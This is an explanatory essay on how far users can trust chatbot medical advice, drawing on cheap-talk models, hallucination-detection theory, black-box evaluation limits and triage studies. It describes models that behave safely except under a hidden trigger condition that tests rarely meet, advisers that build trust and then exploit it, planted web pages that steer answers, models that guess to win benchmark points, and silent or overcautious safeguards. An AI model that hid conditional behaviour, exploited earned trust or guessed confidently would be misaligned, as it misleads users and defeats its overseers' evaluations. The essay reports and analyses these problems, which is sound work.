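Observational equivalence can be deliberate. Someone who wants to sell drug A can choose to write the same text as someone who wants to inform the patient. Economists study this choice with models of cheap talk, in which the sender loses nothing by sending a message and the listener cannot verify it.

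*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender wants a somewhat different action from the one that would be best for the receiver. Each side knows what the other wants, and the receiver interprets every message accordingly. The paper analyses equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour.

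*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through an example in which the truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. We can use this value to represent how well drug A suits a particular patient, and the patient's action to represent how strongly they lean towards taking it. The patient wants the lean to equal the truth, while the sender wants it to be 3/16 higher than the truth.

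Suppose that the sender always told the truth and the patient always believed it. When the truth was 0, the sender would want a lean of 3/16 but get 0, a miss of 3/16. Claiming 1/4 instead would reduce the miss to 1/16. But an honest adviser would also say "1/4" to a patient whom the drug suits a little better, so a patient who reads "1/4" cannot tell whether it is honest or exaggerated from 0. Once the patient realises this, they stop taking the message at face value, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

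Messages can still carry some information. Sobel and Crawford found that, in equilibrium, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth falls in. If the four values in Wolitzky's example are equally likely, then in one equilibrium the sender admits when the truth is 0 and sends the same favourable message in the other three cases. The patient responds to the favourable message with a lean of 1/2, the average of the other three values. The sender admits a truth of 0 because, in that case, the sender prefers no lean to one that overshoots the target by 5/16. The patient can therefore fully believe the bad news but learns little from the favourable message.

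How much a message can convey depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests agree. When they agree completely, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. When the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, as a marketer paid per sale might, Wolitzky notes that no equilibrium of the basic model conveys any information. Whatever the two sides' interests, the model has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

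Sobel and Crawford's receiver knows the direction of the sender's bias, but a person using a chatbot usually does not know the chatbot's. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003), Morgan and Stocken studied investors who are unsure whether a financial analyst shares their interests. They found that any such uncertainty rules out full disclosure, so the existence of dishonest analysts hurts even honest ones. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly deliver unfavourable news but never favourable news, since an analyst who wanted to promote the stock would praise it too.

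Investors seem to give more weight to advice that runs against an analyst's suspected bias. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, predicted that they would react more to bad news than to good, and that the gap would widen as they became more suspicious of the analyst. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions. Professional investors, however, know from long experience that analysts are usually biased towards optimism, while a patient has no similar experience to show which way a chatbot's advice is biased. If only the maker of drug A might be influencing the chatbot, criticism of drug A deserves extra weight, but a rival company could plant criticism just as easily. Similarly, a chatbot might favour "see a doctor tonight" because its provider is worried about lawsuits, or "it can wait" because it has learned to please.

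People are less free to mislead than the cheap-talk model assumes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places that model at one end of a range. At the other end are models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify every statement. Chatbot advice falls in between. A large provider caught taking secret payments would risk its reputation and probably a court case, whereas someone who writes a web page anonymously risks very little. A false claim about a medicine is also much riskier to make with a link to the official leaflet than without one, provided that the patient opens the link.

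The model also covers only people or firms that choose messages for their effects, so it doesn't explain an outdated fact in the training text, which nobody put there to influence this patient. But it explains why a skilful manipulator's text will resemble honest advice, because the manipulator would have reason to remove any visible difference.

### What would a lie detector need?

Perhaps a program could judge the answers that users cannot. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a program is possible in principle. They count any incorrect output as a hallucination, so their result covers falsehoods from every cause.

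They assume a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector does not know which world is real. It receives true statements about the real world one at a time, and it can check whether the chatbot would ever produce a given statement. After each step, it must guess whether all the chatbot's possible outputs are true. The detector succeeds if all its guesses from some point on are right.

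Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can do this exactly when it could solve an older problem called language identification. In that problem, a learner sees example sentences from an unknown language and has to work out which language on a list they come from. E. Mark Gold studied the problem in the 1960s, and Dana Angluin later found the exact condition a collection of languages must meet for a learner to solve it. Very few collections meet that condition.

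Suppose there is an endless numbered list of medicines. In one possible world, drug A is safe in combination with all of them. In the others, it is safe with only the first, only the first two, only the first three, and so on. A chatbot claims that drug A is safe with every medicine on the list. The detector receives true statements such as "drug A is safe with medicine 7", possibly with repetitions. However many it has received, they fit both the world in which drug A is safe with every medicine and the world in which it is safe only up to the highest-numbered medicine mentioned so far.

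An adversary who controls the order of the statements can exploit this. Whenever the detector approves the chatbot, the adversary repeats old statements until the detector withdraws its approval, then adds new ones until it approves again. Either the detector gets stuck on a wrong guess or it changes its mind for ever. True examples alone never rule out the larger set of claims. (Karbasi and colleagues' own illustration, which uses the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, happens to be an easy case, because the largest number that divides all the examples eventually identifies the right set. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

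The detector can do much better if it also receives false statements labelled as false. It can then simply check whether the chatbot would produce any of them. If the chatbot can produce a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear among the labelled examples. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this method works for every list of possible worlds, as long as one can number the worlds and the statements.

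Both halves of the result rest on strong simplifications. Every statement is either true or false, the labels contain no mistakes, the detector has unlimited computing power, and the chatbot produces statements without a question from a user. "Sooner or later" has no time limit. The detector's verdict is certain once it catches the chatbot producing a labelled falsehood, but until then it has no way to determine whether a later example will change its guess. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications mostly make the task easier than it is in practice, so the negative half should carry over to real systems. That seems reasonable for a detector that must always end up right, but the negative half does not rule out one that catches nine falsehoods out of ten.

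More importantly for the patient, the theorem concerns whether a chatbot ever produces a falsehood, which every real chatbot is already known to do. The patient instead wants to know whether this particular sentence about drowsiness is false. The theorem's useful lesson is that seeing more correct statements, however many, may not expose a false one, whereas one reliable label on the claim in question settles it, such as a pharmacist saying "no, that one does make people sleepy."

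### Behaviour that depends on a hidden condition

A user might also trust a chatbot because it has answered many other questions well. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examined what such tests can establish when the tester sees only inputs and outputs. A model could behave exactly like a safe one unless some hidden condition holds. If that condition is rare in the tests but common in actual use, the tests cannot put a reliable upper limit on the risk.

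If a tester picks questions at random and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the condition, it takes 1,000 questions on average to meet it once. By Srivastava's formula, a 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires 2,996 questions, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. Someone who tries a chatbot with twenty questions has about a 2% chance. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not solve the problem in the worst case, because nothing in those answers indicates where the condition lies.

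Srivastava also proved that when tests are this unlikely to meet the condition, every method of estimating the risk has a minimum error. If the expected number of encounters with the condition across all the tests is at most one-sixth, the average error is at least about a fifth of the extra risk in actual use in the worse of two cases, a safe model or an unsafe one. Better statistics cannot reduce the error below this minimum because the answers do not contain the missing information.

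The paper is a preprint by a single author, and one of its proofs, about looking inside models, still contains an abandoned calculation. The results about inputs and outputs don't depend on that proof, and anyone can check the question counts with a calculator. But those results assume something extreme, that the model gives no hint of its hidden behaviour in any other situation. Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

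Worst-case theorems of this sort show that no test can protect against every conceivable model, but a test may still work on the chatbot someone is using. Most wrong answers come from systems that nobody designed to evade tests, so these theorems are a weak reason for a user worried about ordinary mistakes to stop testing. They are a much stronger reason for a government deciding whether to rely on a model that a hostile country may have altered.

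Even so, hidden conditions can arise without anyone designing them. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. A patient with an unusual combination of kidney disease and epilepsy is in a similar position if the provider tested its chatbot mainly on healthy adults. The condition can also simply be the topic of the question. A planted page about drug A affects questions about drug A, and the patient could ask about geography, tax and fifty other medicines without getting an answer that the page had influenced.

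### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

If a chatbot is given the same facts twice and says once that the symptoms can wait until morning and once that they cannot, at least one answer is false. This is true whatever the chatbot's motives and whatever the user believed beforehand. If it says both times that they can wait, both answers may be true or both may be false. The answers alone can therefore show a user that a chatbot is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

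By a rough calculation from the earlier figures, if the answer does not reverse, the probability that it is sound rises from 85% to 90%. The probability of honest error falls from 10% to about 6%, and that of structural influence from 4% to 3%. The probability of manipulation rises very slightly, to 1.1%. Passing the test counts only against explanations that would probably have led to a failure, and a careful manipulator expects to pass.

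Further passes help less than they seem to. If the user asked ten such pairs of questions, found no reversals, and counted each pair as independent evidence, the posterior probability of soundness would rise to about 98%, and that of honest error would fall almost to zero. The probability of manipulation would be 1.6%, higher than at the start, making it the most likely remaining problem. Treating the pairs as independent is also much too generous, because an error that the model learned from its training text can persist through every rewording, in which case ten passes may provide no more evidence than one.

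Checking answers against an outside source is better evidence than checking their consistency, because it tests whether they are true. But a chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering twenty questions in a row correctly. A good record also does not guarantee good motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose aims they do not know. Accurate and useful service builds trust, so someone with other aims can benefit from serving well for a while and then exploiting that trust. For example, a firm that wanted its chatbot to sell one expensive drug would have good reason to keep it accurate about other drugs, such as aspirin.

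A contradiction proves that one statement is false, but not which one or how often the chatbot is wrong. Two answers may also only seem to contradict each other. If the user mentioned chest pain in one chat but not in the other, a reliable adviser should have given different answers.

### A change in the answer does not identify a motive

Changing only one detail of a question can help people see whether that detail affects a chatbot's answer. If a patient describes identical symptoms twice and adds "I'm probably just tired" only once, a difference between the replies suggests that the remark mattered. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so one pair of replies could differ by chance. A careful tester would ask both versions many times and compare how often each conclusion appears.

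This is better evidence than a pattern someone merely notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, but bullying or neglect at home might cause both. An experimenter who decides at random which children play the games can rule out such a common cause. Similarly, someone who decides which questions contain the remark about tiredness knows that nothing else caused the difference.

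Changing one detail of a question can show that the detail affects a chatbot's advice, but not whether the provider intended the effect. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug more often when the question uses its brand name instead of its generic name. We would expect this if the training text praised the brand more, if the provider favored its advertisers, or if the manufacturer had planted pages promoting the drug.

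A researcher who inserts a drug advertisement and measures its effect on a chatbot's recommendations knows where the influence came from, but a patient who finds the same effect in an ordinary chat does not. Identifying the source would require other evidence, such as the system prompt, the retrieved pages, a contract or a record of payment.

The patient could also ask the chatbot directly whether anyone paid for its recommendation. An honest system would say no if nobody had, and so would a system whose owner wanted to hide a payment, so a denial is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A "yes" would be more surprising, but a model can invent a payment as readily as a side effect. Either reply comes from the system whose impartiality is in question, so the patient would still need to look for a contract.

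## Honest error

A chatbot can be wrong about drug A even when no contract, hidden instruction or planted page has influenced its answer. Such an error usually reads as confidently as a correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in autumn.

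### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from the training text. Their argument compares writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks a program to separate them. Any language model can do this job by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If it sorts badly, it will also write falsehoods, and the paper proves how the two failures are related:

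error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore give false birthdays at least 19% of the time, minus δ.

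Sorting works well when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow none, so a model can only memorise them, and it will struggle with those that rarely appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. By the same logic, a model's answer should be fairly safe on a common side effect of a common drug, which thousands of pages mention, and much riskier on a rare interaction between two drugs, which perhaps a single case report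 describes.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this argument, which leaves out the user's question and the option of saying "I don't know". Both versions assume the training text has no errors, so real models should do worse. But the theorem covers only pretrained models before any further training. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything.

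Other theorists have concluded that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. The two results are compatible, because "I don't know" also fails to match the correct answer, though it misleads nobody. No theorem rules out a chatbot that admits ignorance about the rare interaction, which is what the patient needs.

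### What the scoring rewards

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the highest safe dose of a drug. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better on average even when the chance of being right is slim. Of ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

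If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, guessing raises the model's average score when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The guess about the dose would now score −0.4 points on average with a penalty of 1 and −1.8 with a penalty of 3.

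OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The penalized scores in this table are calculated from the post's percentages.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
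| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A user who acts on the answers would be much better off with the other model. If the scoring deducted at least one point for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

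*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the paper, shows how this can discourage a developer from fixing the problem. The researchers had each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two versions disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A company that adopted the method would make its product more trustworthy but rank lower on the leaderboard.

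This shows that the incentive exists, but not how many errors it causes. Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper work at OpenAI, which chooses what to reward in its own training, so outside leaderboards are not solely responsible. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings also rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

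Developers can evidently do something about invented answers, because models differ enormously in how often they give them. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on made-up species of microbe, and explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The best result came from gpt-5-nano, a small model that did slightly better than the full-sized GPT-5. This fits the point in OpenAI's post that a model can know little and still recognise what it doesn't know.

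### Five kinds of honest error

The birthday answers are an example of confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes to answering without enough knowledge. A confabulation looks like a precise detail, such as a percentage, a date or the title of a journal article. Users cannot recognize it from a single answer, but they can often detect it by asking the question again.

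When an error is stable, a user who asks again gets the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training text, or it may weigh the evidence badly in the same way on every attempt. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, researchers tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, setting it to almost always pick its most probable next word. Its answers became more repeatable, but it still underrated cases with warning signs.

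Outdated information is a stable error that used to be true. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a model is trained on text available up to a cutoff date, including facts that were already out of date by then. An outdated answer will seem coherent and may match several older web pages. The user can sometimes catch the error with a newer document, such as the leaflet in this month's box of tablets.

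When a chatbot misreads the question, its answer may be true but beside the point. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recorded people discussing fictional medical cases with chatbots. In one conversation the chatbot expanded only on the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the case. In another it recommended calling a partial US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. These are the easiest errors for a layperson to spot, provided they remember exactly what they asked.

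Missing context is harder to notice because the answer suits the question as typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and 16 began with a message that contained only part of the relevant information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those, whereas a doctor would have asked about them. Someone who types "headache since this evening, can it wait?" without saying that it came on within seconds may get sensible advice for an ordinary headache, with no sign that anything is missing.

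A single error can belong to more than one of these types. In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride (table salt). It suggested sodium bromide, and some weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians asked ChatGPT the same question, it suggested bromide again, without warning that it is toxic. The repetition suggests a stable error. Missing context may also have contributed, since bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses and the man's question may not have made clear that he meant to eat it. The case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people have asked about salt and got a safe answer.

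### What happens when people use the chatbot

Tests of medical knowledge usually give the model a complete description of the case. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, tested what happens when members of the public have to describe the case and interpret the reply themselves. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

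The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, decide what to do and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

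When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

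In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario, so some information never reached the chatbots. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

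Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people sent very similar messages about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to today. The participants were playing a part for £2.25, and a person with a real headache may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, were also getting old when the results appeared, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily help users. When they replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients did better than the real people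 and barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A newer model's score on written cases is therefore not enough to show whether it helps people more.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature meant partly to help people judge how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives played the symptoms down. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

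ChatGPT Health chose a level of care that was too low in 52% of the emergencies. This widely reported figure represents 33 of 64 answers about only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs, including a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

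Reassurance from friends or relatives affected recommendations only in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels. In those cases, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all the changes in these cases were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 answers that changed after such a remark were still medically acceptable. A remark like "My husband says it's nothing" may therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but this test gives little reason to think that it would make a chatbot miss a clear emergency.

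Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, criticised the test for forbidding clarifying questions and requiring a single-letter answer, which isn't how people use a chatbot. They gave the same four emergency descriptions to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table gives the share of answers they scored as less urgent than "go to the emergency department now".

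| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original test | 17% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | 21% | 50% |

Every prose answer in a patient's wording that counted as a miss told the patient to see someone the same day. These answers often added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a reading was high or they couldn't take a reading. The four-level scale has no level for "today", so the judges scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". The doctor who checked a sample of the answers didn't agree that the asthma case had to go to the emergency department.

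Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. An earlier version of their paper made the broader claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew it after their second experiment suggested the opposite. Because the models gave a new answer in each format, the researchers can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

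Their criticism means the 52% can't be used to estimate how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. But models in both studies repeatedly placed the asthma case below the top level of urgency when they had only a description of symptoms, which is all that most people at home can offer. Someone who asks at eleven at night whether the symptoms can wait until tomorrow may wait if the answer is "within 24 to 48 hours" rather than "now." The user has little reason to suspect advice like "See a doctor in the next day or two," because it sounds responsible.

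### How often current models are wrong

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. They wrote 50 cases, half of them emergencies, and submitted each one three times in Chinese without further instructions. The chatbots chose correctly between the emergency department, an ordinary appointment and staying at home in 89% of the 900 answers. Each recognised between 93% and 100% of emergencies, and four missed none.

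A chatbot could choose the right destination and still give unsafe advice. Two urologists found clinically relevant errors in 12.3% of the answers and classed 3.1% of all answers as dangerous, because they could delay treatment or encourage unsafe self-care. Repeating the question could also change the recommendation. The three answers to the same question all agreed in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the chatbot.

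Results for breathing problems are less reassuring. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots, using 50 answers from each about high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These results may differ from the urology figures as much because of the illnesses as because of the models. A twisted testicle has distinctive symptoms, whereas the danger of an asthma attack depends on how it develops.

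How far an answer falls short matters too. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports how triage tools for patients performed on 10,030 emergency cases. Staff rank such cases from 1, the most urgent, to 5. One tool underrated the urgency of 67% of the level 1 cases, but almost always by a single level. Another underrated 85% of them and placed 45% at level 3, 4 or 5. Counting only the misses would make the two tools look more alike than they are.

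For factual questions outside triage, the firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions in fields that include health and law. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% right. Its overall score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong and declined to answer about 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers more than twice as often as it declined to answer. GPT-6 Astra got fewer questions right but had the highest overall score, 44, so it must also have given fewer wrong answers.

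The same test also yields a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.1 that would be 24 out of 33, or about 73%, although roughly three-quarters of all its responses were either right or an admission of ignorance. None of these figures is the chance that a particular answer about two common drugs is wrong, because the test setters chose difficult questions and most users ask easier ones.

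### Whether a confident answer is more likely to be right

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Models can be quite good at this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less closely after further training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes other research that found usable signals of uncertainty inside larger models. However, the patient sees only the wording of the answer, not these probabilities.

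Asking the chatbot to state its confidence may not help much. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required a confidence rating with every recommendation. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A "high" rating was therefore at most about 1.05 times as likely for a missed emergency as for the answers overall. Because this ratio is so close to 1, a "high" rating should hardly change how much a user trusts the advice.

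Models can adjust somewhat when told the penalty for a wrong answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5's average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question explained the scoring. But with penalties of 3 and 9, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero even with the scoring explained, so they would have done better to decline every question. These higher penalties are closer to the situation of the person at home, because a missed emergency is far worse than a lost night's sleep.

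People may still treat a confident tone as evidence. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their decisions, one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That is an anecdote, but the fact that participants chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions supports it. Any signs of uncertainty they noticed in the text did little to help them find the right condition.

### What the user would otherwise have had

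A person at home at night usually can't see a doctor, so the alternative to a chatbot is more likely to be a search engine, a relative or a guess. In the Oxford study, people who consulted a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those who used their usual methods. GPT-4o alone, given the full scenario, was right 65% of the time, compared with 43% for participants overall. Much of that gap might therefore close if users described their symptoms more fully or chatbots asked better questions.

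Chatbots also often err on the side of caution. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors recommended more urgent care than necessary. With an ordinary prompt, the models caught both emergencies in the test every time, but recognised only 13% of the cases in which people could safely look after themselves. Two emergencies are too few to show that models rarely miss one. The ChatGPT Health test also found excess caution, with 65% of the answers about harmless complaints sending the patient to a doctor, though never to the emergency department. An unnecessary appointment takes time and money, but most people would accept several to avoid one missed stroke.

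Purpose-built triage tools have a reasonable record in ordinary care. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, tools underrated the urgency of 2% to 17% of cases, and no study reported serious harm from their advice. In one study, a tool overrated urgency in 29% of cases, compared with 57% for the symptom checker Ada. These results don't transfer directly to a general chatbot, which answers questions on any subject and has no fixed list of things to ask about chest pain. Studies can also miss harm if they don't follow patients for long enough.

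Relying on a chatbot is easiest to justify for tasks where someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), describes chatbots as useful for explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. The person with two prescriptions could ask a chatbot which questions about drowsiness and interactions to put to the pharmacist. If the chatbot invents a side effect, the pharmacist can correct the error before the patient takes any tablets.

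## Rules and safeguards that shape answers

A chatbot can also withhold an answer it is able to give. If the patient with two prescriptions asks for the highest safe dose of drug A, the provider may have a rule against stating it, even if the figure appears thousands of times in the training text. Such a rule is a form of structural influence. Some rules make the chatbot refuse openly, while others change the answer without any sign in it that they did.

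| Form, from most to least visible | What appears on the screen | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the chatbot won't answer | Usually the exact rule |
| Advice to see a professional | The advice | Whether the symptoms or a rule prompted it |
| Labelled fallback | A notice and the name of another model | What the chosen model would have written |
| Unlabelled change of model | An ordinary answer, perhaps in a different tone | The change |
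| Silent omission | An answer that looks complete | The missing item |
| Silently weakened answer | An answer that looks like the model's best | That a better one was possible |

### Refusals and referrals

A refusal is evidence about the provider's rules, not about the facts of the matter. A filter that reacts to the words "highest dose" would block the question even for a mild painkiller, so a patient whose chatbot won't state the highest safe dose of drug A has little reason to conclude that the drug is unusually dangerous. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of such questions whatever the drug. The likelihood ratio between a dangerous drug and a mild one is then 1, and the refusal leaves the odds unchanged. If the filter blocked 90% of questions about dangerous drugs and 60% of those about mild ones, the ratio would still be only 1.5. (Both sets of figures are invented.) A refusal also doesn't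 show that the chatbot had the right figure, since a model that would have guessed wrongly can refuse in the same words.

Filters can also change when the medical facts have not. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked it from answering almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, describes a new version that intervened about 85% less often in the company's own tests. The new version should let more questions through, including those about lab results and symptoms. Someone who asked Fable 5 about the same blood test in July and again in late August could have received different responses solely because the filters had changed.

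Something the user didn't type may trigger the filters. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A patient might ask an ordinary question about drowsiness, and a page of toxicology data in the search results could set off the filter.

Advice to see a doctor is harder to interpret than a refusal. It may reflect a judgement about the symptoms, or the provider may want it in every medical answer. In the ChatGPT Health test, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor in 65% of its answers about harmless complaints. If we assume that it would do so in 95% of its answers about complaints that need a doctor, the advice is only about 1.5 times as likely when the person needs a doctor as when they don't.

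A referral tied to a detail is better evidence that the chatbot noticed something alarming than a generic referral is. "Go tonight if the pain spreads to your arm" depends on what the person described and gives them a symptom to watch for. "Please consult a healthcare professional" would fit any symptom, so the person can't tell from it whether the chatbot noticed anything alarming. Someone who has learned to skip that sentence may also skip it when they need care.

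### Labelled fallback

A fallback replaces the chosen model with another one when a safety filter flags a request. The filters in Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, check for cyberattack techniques, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model by collecting its outputs, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. The software reruns a flagged request on a less capable Claude model, which according to Anthropic is currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cyberattacks. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

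The label means that something in the conversation resembled a restricted topic. For the question about the highest safe dose, that topic would probably be toxicology, which remains on Anthropic's list. The label doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, or even that it's worse than Fable's would have been. Anthropic expects Opus to answer most legitimate requests well, and a question about whether a common drug causes drowsiness hardly needs the strongest model. But that expectation is the company's own, and the patient can't see what Fable would have written.

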